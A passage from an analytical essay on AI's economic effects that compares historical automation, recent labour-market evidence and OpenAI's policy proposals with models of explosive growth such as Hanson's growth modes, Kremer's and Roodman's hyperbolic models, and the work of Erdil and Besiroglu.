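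Crafts estimates that steam power added only about 0.02 percentage points a year to the growth of output per worker between 1800 and 1830. Early engines burned too much coal to be worth using in most places. Steam's contribution peaked at 0.41 points a year between 1850 and 1870, nearly a century after James Watt patented his engine. Even in 1851, textiles, metals and machine-making together employed only 13% of workers.

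Crafts concludes that British industrialisation is not an example of rapid labour-saving technology cutting workers' share of income. That is a problem for optimists as well as pessimists, because if British machines improved too slowly to threaten most people's livelihoods, the fact that most people kept their livelihoods is weak evidence about machines that improve quickly.

Some workers did face rapid change, and the handloom weavers are the best-known case. When machines made yarn cheap, weavers were in demand, and their pay rose from 75 pence a week in 1770 to 276 in 1805. After factories adopted the power loom, weavers' pay fell back to 75 pence by 1830, and their number fell from 240,000 in 1820 to 43,000 in 1850. Over roughly the same decades, lower-middle-class families grew from 9% to 15% of the total as new kinds of work appeared, but those jobs might have gone to the weavers'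 grandchildren, which would have done little to help the weavers themselves.

### Bargaining power

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue in their book *Power and Progress* (2023) that better technology raises wages only under certain conditions. Employers must want more workers, which happens when machines create new tasks rather than only replacing people in old ones. Workers also need enough power to claim part of the gain. For decades, demand for British workers was weak and they had little power. Mill owners sought machines that replaced skilled workers, unions were illegal until 1824, and most men could not vote. Acemoglu and Johnson attribute the later improvement to industries such as the railways, which created many new jobs, and to unions and political reform.

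Frey also thinks the Luddites, who broke textile machines in the 1810s, failed because they lacked political influence. In 1769, Parliament had made destroying machinery punishable by death.

Politics explains only part of this. British wages began to catch up in the 1840s, when most workers still had no vote, and Allen's account of investment fits that timing better. In the American telephone exchanges, company unions had replaced the operators' independent ones by the early 1920s, yet the next generation of young women found work because employers wanted office workers. Demand for labour can therefore be enough to restore employment. Bargaining power matters more for pay, hours and how displaced workers fare while they wait for new work. Little in the British or American record suggests that they receive much help unless somebody makes employers or governments provide it.

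Both conditions could fail with AI. Dean Ball's worry about public bargaining power, described earlier, concerns the second. The first may be more likely to fail, because earlier machines left people a wide range of mental work to move into. A woman who could no longer become an operator could become a typist, since no machine could take dictation and correct the grammar. AI now does much of what typists, clerks and junior analysts do, and it may learn whatever new office tasks employers invent.

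That does not make mass unemployment inevitable. People could still work where AI's advantage over them is smallest, and customers may prefer a human nurse or teacher even when a machine is competent. But having work does not guarantee a good wage. If an AI system can do a task for $2 an hour, employers have little reason to pay a person much more for the same result. Altman could therefore be right that people will find things to do, even if many of them earn less.

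### Jobs since ChatGPT

The clearest evidence of harm so far concerns young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University, used payroll records covering millions of American workers. After late 2022, employment among people aged 22 to 25 fell by 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones. There was no such fall among older workers in the same occupations, and pay changed little. The comparison controls for anything that affected a whole firm, such as higher interest rates, but not for everything that might have made firms hire fewer junior programmers in particular.

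In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI and linked their answers to official records. Two years after ChatGPT appeared, they found practically no effect on earnings or hours, and could rule out average effects larger than about 1%. These workers mostly used the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, which could do far less than today's agents. Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, economists at the AI company Anthropic, reported in March 2026 that unemployment had not clearly risen among the most exposed American workers. But they found tentative evidence that young people were starting jobs in exposed occupations about 14% less often than in 2022.

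These findings are compatible, because firms can stop hiring juniors long before they dismiss anyone, and average earnings will barely move. The Stanford result resembles the fall in the number of young telephone operators, but it does not show whether the young people found other work. In the telephone case, later generations fared tolerably because they did find other work.

In May 2026 Altman told a banking conference in Sydney that he had expected AI to have eliminated more entry-level white-collar jobs by then. He was glad to have been wrong, according to TechRadar's *'I'm delighted to be wrong about this'*. In August he explained on a podcast with David Senra that he had expected rapid disruption after GPT-4 appeared in 2023, but "the economy just has so much inertia", since people keep buying from the same companies and working in the same way. He admitted that he still does his own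 email although he has AI that could do it, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman says AI still has not had its iPhone moment*. He now thinks the industry has been "too ambitious on timelines", and is grateful for a slower and smoother transition.

This supports his 2024 prediction that most jobs would change slowly, and also means that he had not fully believed it. The history of the telephone suggests some caution about the word "smoother". Feigenbaum and Gross point out in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (2021) that AT&T did not finish automating its network until 1978, nearly a century after mechanical switching was invented. In any one town, though, most of the operators' jobs went at once, so a change that is slow nationally can still be sudden for the people who lose their work.

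Inertia also varies widely between workplaces. OpenAI says that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation was using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work, with people still setting priorities and judging results. *What will be left for us to work on?*, an essay on the website Normal Tech, argues, by contrast, that even software companies will need decades to reorganise around AI. Steam and dial telephones both fit that forecast. But if habits are holding AI back, competition from firms with different habits could make the reorganisation considerably faster.

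### OpenAI's "New Deal"

OpenAI's account of history has become less reassuring than the lamplighter passage. By October 2025, OpenAI's *AI at Work* acknowledged that "some jobs will disappear". Its April 2026 policy paper, "Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age", goes further. It says earlier transitions brought "real disruption and dislocation" and "required proactive political choices" before most people shared in the gains. Gardels, in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*, quotes the paper's examples, the American reforms of the Progressive Era and the New Deal. The New Deal began in 1933, half a century after Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York. If AI follows that example, much of the protection will come too late for the first people who need it.

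The paper also concedes that if AI benefits only a few, "we will have failed to deliver on its promise". As remedies, OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* proposes shifting taxes towards capital as income from work shrinks, and automatically expanding cash payments, training and wage insurance when disruption passes a set threshold. Employers would turn some of the productivity gains into higher pay or shorter hours, and a public wealth fund would give every citizen a stake in AI's growth. These measures address who owns the machines and who gets help during the transition, which Altman's 2024 remedy of cheap computing power did not.

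They are also vague, since the paper does not settle how to finance the fund. Gardels, who admires the proposal, points to an earlier idea of Altman's, under which large companies would hand over shares worth 2.5% of their market value each year. For every $1 trillion of company value, this would raise $25 billion a year, or roughly $75 for each American. The tax would therefore have to cover a very large part of the stock market, or the fund would have to build up for many years, before it could replace anyone's wages.

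Soribel Feliz, a former adviser in the US Senate, said that senators had heard all of this in 2023 and 2024, but that the means to carry it out were missing. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment called the paper "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism", arguing that changes this large will not happen without a hard political fight. Goldman (2026) quotes both in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, fears instead that such plans would entangle business with government, and thinks practical reforms could manage the transition without social upheaval.

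Feliz and Leicht have the stronger case, because British and American workers waited so long for protection. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, welcomed the paper's ideas on auditing AI and reporting incidents. But he told Goldman that a political fund whose biggest donor is OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was opposing Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had written New York's AI safety law. Calvin wants OpenAI to stop attacking politicians who promote policies it now endorses. Leicht goes further and wants the AI industry to spend its lobbying money on getting such policies passed.

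## How does a new "age" compare with models of growth transitions?

*The Intelligence Age* gives no growth rate, though any plan for sharing AI's gains depends on how large they are. Altman expects the world a century from now to seem as rich to us as today's world would seem to a lamplighter. Growth of 2% a year could achieve that without a new age, since it doubles output every 35 years and increases it about sevenfold in a century. Output per person in the United States has long grown at roughly that rate. Erdil and Besiroglu point out in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023) that electricity, cars, aeroplanes and computers sustained this rate but did not noticeably raise it.

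Researchers call growth of world output above about 30% a year explosive growth. At 30% a year, output doubles every 2.6 years and grows about 14-fold in a decade. The sevenfold gain that takes a century at 2% takes seven and a half years. A lamplighter who arrived a hundred years later would be astonished at either rate, but people living through the change could easily tell the two rates apart.

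If AI begins a new age in the economic sense, the growth rate should change. Researchers model past changes in the rate either as a few jumps between steady rates or as a continuous climb.

### Jumps between growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson describes history as a series of jumps between growth modes, periods in which the world economy grows at a roughly steady exponential rate, each with its own doubling time. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted a curve to 54 estimates of world output, the earliest for about two million BC. Nobody recorded output for most of that time, so the early figures are in effect population estimates. De Long (1998), in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C*, had multiplied population by estimated income per person, which stayed near subsistence until industrialisation. Hanson replaced the oldest figures in De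 Long's series with newer ones, based partly on genetic evidence.

Hanson treats each growth mode as a quantity that grows at its own constant rate. He combines an old mode x with a new mode y using the formula (x^a + y^a)^(1/a). When a is 1, the two add up. A larger a makes the new mode take over more abruptly, and a value near zero makes the change very gradual. The best fit gives an a of 2.4 for the arrival of farming and 0.094 for industry. Hanson suggests that farming competed with hunting for land and labour, whereas farming and industry helped each other, since better farming freed workers for factories and industrial technology spread to farms.

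| Growth mode | Doubling time | Largest part of the economy from | Growth compared with the mode before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 246 times faster |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | about 144 times faster |

On its own, the industrial mode would double every 6.3 years. The world economy has never doubled that fast. When Hanson was writing, it doubled about every 15 years because the older, slower mode still held back overall growth.

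Hanson assumes that the jump to the next mode will be as large as an earlier one. Dividing 6.3 years by 144 gives a doubling time of 2.3 weeks, and dividing it by 246 gives 1.3 weeks. At one doubling every two weeks, output would grow 67-million-fold in a year.

Two jumps are very few to extrapolate from. Hanson adds a third by treating the growth of animal brains before humans as an earlier mode, but brain size doesn't measure output. The predicted doubling time also depends on the formula. A plain sum of four exponentials fits the data almost as well (an average error of 1.8% instead of 1.7%) and gives a next doubling time of anywhere from about three weeks to four years. The predicted dates of the next mode are even less reliable. If the industrial mode had lasted for as many doublings of output as the earlier ones, the next mode would have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Another way of counting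 gives 2067 or 2075. In the abstract of a later version, Hanson wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

Hanson has also modelled machine intelligence directly, using the falling cost of computing instead of ancient history. Erdil and Besiroglu report that this model gave growth of about 40% a year, or one doubling every two years. That would still be explosive, but about fifty times slower than the historical extrapolation.

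### Growth that keeps speeding up

Under hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises as the population or economy gets larger, so a single process can describe history without separate growth modes. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, explains this by a feedback between population and technology. An invention takes the same work to create however many people use it. A population twice as large has twice as many potential inventors, so its technology improves twice as fast, and better technology feeds more people.

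In Kremer's simplest model, output is A·p^α, where A is the level of technology, p is population, the amount of land is fixed, and α is less than one. Income per person is A·p^(α−1), which falls as more people crowd onto the same land. Kremer follows Malthus in assuming that population adjusts until income per person returns to a fixed level. Population must then grow 1/(1 − α) times as fast as technology. If technology grows at the rate g·p, in proportion to the number of people, then the growth rate of population is:

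(1/p)·dp/dt = g·p/(1 − α)

The right-hand side would be a constant for exponential growth, but here it contains p, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 1,000 years, the next takes 500, then 250, then 125. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into 2,000 years, at the end of which the population is infinite.

In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted such a curve to world population and predicted, not very seriously, that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026, a date that has now passed. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved, because people in richer societies have fewer children. Kremer's fuller model allows for this.

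*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) applied the idea to world output since 10,000 BC. In its model the growth rate is s·Y^B, where Y is output and s is a constant. Roodman estimates B at about 0.55, so the growth rate rises by about 46% each time output doubles. If B is above zero, output becomes infinite in finite time. Roodman also added random shocks, such as plagues and wars, to simulate thousands of alternative histories. In the median simulation starting from 2019, output becomes infinite in 2047, with a margin of 16 years either way.

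Roodman also tested the model against events by fitting it to data up to 1700 and simulating what came next. Actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulations. Output was also unusually high in 1870 and 1913, and has been unusually low since 1990. The industrial revolution therefore looks like more than an ordinary fluctuation around a smooth trend, which favours Hanson's jumps.

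Roodman does not expect infinite output. He takes the result as a sign that self-reinforcing growth is unstable and can also turn into decline. When his model includes natural resources that the economy uses up faster than they recover, the boom ends in a collapse.

### How much the old data can support

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) argues that the ancient data are too poor to tell whether growth accelerated smoothly or in separate jumps. As far as he could tell, Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all come from one speculative paragraph in an older book.

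Modest errors in the population estimates are enough to change whether growth appears to speed up. In Kremer's table, population doubled about every 1,850 years between 10,000 BC and AD 1, and about every 1,130 years from then until 1500, so growth seems to have sped up. But if 255 million people were alive in AD 1, not 170 million, the doubling times would be about 1,670 and 2,030 years, and growth would have slowed down. An error of that size is quite possible, since De Long mentions one estimate for around 5000 BC that is eight times as high as the others. The models also share their sources. De Long took his population figures from Kremer, and Hanson took most of his data from De Long.

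Garfinkel concludes that a single jump around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well as a long hyperbolic trend. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied that the better data, from after 1500, show growth speeding up continuously and fit three clean exponentials very badly. In a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman accepted that growth may accelerate in episodes and that those episodes may all be over, but pointed out that Hanson's episodes also end in an explosion if continued into the future.

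The models all include a large acceleration in growth around the Industrial Revolution. That is a good reason not to assume today's rate is permanent, but whether growth will accelerate again depends on what caused the earlier acceleration and whether AI could have the same effect.

### Why AI might restart the acceleration

In Kremer's account, higher output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. The feedback weakened when rising incomes stopped producing larger families. AI could restore it, because a company can spend its earnings on computers that do people's work. Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Coefficient Giving, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, found that standard growth models typically predict explosive growth once capital can replace labour very effectively. Davidson put the chance of explosive growth this century at 30%, assuming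 that sufficiently advanced AI arrives.

Erdil and Besiroglu first model growth driven by research. Output is A·K^β, where A is technology and K is capital, which now includes AI workers. Ideas get harder to find as technology advances. Estimates for the United States imply that a lasting 1% increase in research effort eventually raises productivity by about 0.32%. Growth accelerates if β + 0.32 is greater than 1, so β has to be above 0.68. Duplicating every machine and worker should roughly double output, which would make β about 1. Even if shortages of land or energy reduced β to 0.8, growth would still accelerate.

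Growth could also become explosive without any new ideas, if digital workers are cheap enough. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that the computing hardware for one would cost about $15,000 at 2023 prices, assuming software as efficient as the human brain. An economy that invested a fifth of its output could then expand its digital workforce fast enough to grow by 30% a year. If the brain's computing power is ten times greater than they assumed, which is within the range of expert estimates, the economy could not grow that fast at those prices. They also estimated that all the world's computers could run at most 100 million digital workers, fewer than the 165 million people in the American labour force, so this growth would first require many more chips.

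Automation could raise output greatly even if some tasks still needed people, but those tasks would become bottlenecks. If AI draws up building plans in seconds, houses still go up only as fast as bricklayers can work. Let f be the fraction of tasks that machines cannot do, and suppose they do the rest almost without limit. Output then rises by a factor of f^((1−ρ)/ρ), where ρ is a negative number that becomes more negative as tasks become harder to substitute for one another. If f is 10% and ρ is −1, output rises 100-fold. If f is 25% and ρ is −2, it rises only eightfold. A 100-fold rise within 17 years would be explosive growth, but over 50 years it would amount to less than 10% a year.

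### Bottlenecks and regulation

Land and energy leave a lot of room for growth. Erdil and Besiroglu note that towns and cities cover about 1.5% of the Earth's habitable land, and that sunlight delivers roughly a thousand times the energy people use. Building fast enough may be harder. China sustained growth of about 10% a year and briefly reached about 15%, so explosive growth would require the whole world to grow twice as fast as China did at its peak. China was also catching up by copying technology that richer countries already had. AI might speed up construction as well as research, but robots would have to become much better and more numerous first.

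People may also insist on human teachers, therapists or judges, and unreliable AI may need human supervisors. Either would raise f in the model. Erdil and Besiroglu think that people would want a human for only 5% to 10% of tasks, which would still allow an enormous increase in output. They think slow automation is a more plausible obstacle. Even a 10,000-fold increase in output, if spread over 80 years, would mean growth of only about 12% a year.

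Governments could hold AI back too. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that they could do so everywhere for decades, because the rewards for ignoring the restrictions would be so large. From the 1780s England banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers to try to keep its industrial technology at home. Smugglers got around the bans, and by the 1840s the government had given up. This is a weak precedent for AI because a data centre is much harder to hide than a spinning machine. AI may become easier to hide, though, if better methods reduce the computing power it needs.

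Erdil and Besiroglu consider each objection unlikely, or very unlikely, to prevent explosive growth by itself. If AI can do most or all jobs, they think explosive growth this century is about as likely as not.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that such forecasts rest on a knife edge. If the returns to adding capital diminish even slightly, growth eventually slows, and if they increase, output accelerates towards infinity. This fairly describes the version without new ideas, where rapid growth lasts only if returns stay exactly constant, though the slowdown might come only after the economy had grown enormously. Once AI also does research, growth accelerates for any β above 0.68, which is a broad range. The 0.32 figure is more doubtful, because it comes from an economy of human researchers and nobody knows whether it would hold for AI.

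### Forecasts and the 2026 figures

Many economists have predicted far smaller effects. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add about 1% to American output over ten years, or a tenth of a percentage point a year. He multiplied the share of tasks exposed to AI by the share of those tasks that companies could profitably automate within a decade, and by the average cost saving. His calculation leaves out faster science and AI that improves AI, so it could not have produced a forecast of explosive growth.

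In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) compare forecasts of AI's effect on economic growth. The low ones range from a marginal effect to a gain of a few percent over a decade, while the highest are explosive. They attribute the difference largely to assumptions about AI, since the low forecasts are based only on models like GPT-4 and the high ones on AI that can do nearly any intellectual task and improve itself. Acemoglu's estimate is now mainly of historical interest, because today's agents do work that the chatbots of 2023 could not. The high forecasts depend on AI replacing people across most of the economy, which it has not yet done.

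Output is still growing at an ordinary pace. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects the world economy to grow by 3.1% in 2026, after 3.5% in 2025, and the American economy by 2.3%, according to Fortune's *Just 32 countries account for 95% of global economic growth, IMF warns* (2026). AI may be helping more than those numbers suggest, because IMF economists say the AI boom is offsetting some of the damage from expensive oil and gas. But a boom in building data centres is not evidence that AI has made workers elsewhere more productive.

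Productivity is a better test of that. American output per hour rose by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives an annualised rate of 3.6% for that quarter, though only 0.3% in manufacturing. Because quarterly figures are volatile, the better guide is the annual figure, which is close to the 2% yearly growth of an ordinary century.

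The 2026 figures count against Hanson's preferred fit, which implies world growth of nearly 6% by now, and rising. The IMF does not measure output exactly as De Long did, but the gap between its growth figures and Hanson's is wide.

Ordinary growth in total output today is only weak evidence against explosive growth later. Suppose that automated production makes up 0.1% of the economy and doubles every year. At first it adds only a tenth of a percentage point to growth, too little to notice in the national accounts. After seven doublings it would add more than ten points a year. The size and growth of the automated sector would therefore reveal such a change earlier than total output would. Hanson cautions, however, that fast-growing sectors almost always slow down as they become large relative to the whole economy.

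### Altman beside the models

In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman comes closest to the models of explosive growth. The faster research and robot-building robots in his account match the two feedback loops that Erdil and Besiroglu describe, one through ideas and the other through workers. His "one smooth curve" fits less well, since growth speeds up in both Hanson's model and the hyperbolic ones.

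The time scales differ too. Altman's "few thousand days" refers to the arrival of superintelligence, not to when output would respond. Erdil and Besiroglu's even odds of explosive growth cover the rest of the century. Steam took most of a century to make much difference to British growth. AI could spread far faster, but chip factories and power stations still take years to build.

The abundant computing power and energy Altman calls for would remove some bottlenecks, but in the models, growth accelerates mainly because machines replace people in nearly every task, including research. If AI remained a tool that made human workers more productive, labour would still be scarce and growth might stay near its old rate. Altman's essay describes AI both ways, so it does not commit him to either outcome.

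Erdil and Besiroglu give explosive growth a definition that statisticians can check. World output in one year must be at least 30% above its previous peak, so recovery from a disaster doesn't count. Altman has given no comparable test for an Intelligence Age, and his "massive prosperity" could describe the world of 2124 after a century of 2% growth.

Fast growth also doesn't guarantee higher wages. In Kremer's simple model, output accelerates for thousands of years while income per person stays the same, because a larger population absorbs every gain. Digital workers could have a similar effect on pay by making labour abundant. Their owners would receive the extra output, so average income could soar while wages fell. O'Neill and colleagues argue that if AI replaced most labour, governments would need measures such as a wealth tax and a universal basic income to prevent rising inequality.

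Bottlenecks could protect wages for a time. If machines can do nine tasks out of ten, the tenth becomes very valuable, and the people who do it may earn far more than they do now. The bricklayers in Erdil and Besiroglu's example would be rich until robots could lay bricks. But the same bottlenecks limit growth, so workers are safest in the versions of the model where output grows least.

American pay grew a little more slowly than productivity in the third quarter of 2026. Newsroom America reports that labour costs per unit of output fell at an annual rate of 0.7%. Productivity rose by 3.6%, so hourly pay rose by about 2.9% before inflation. Workers' share of the value of what they produced therefore shrank, unless the prices of those products also fell. One quarter is far too short to establish another Engels' pause, and such gaps often reverse.
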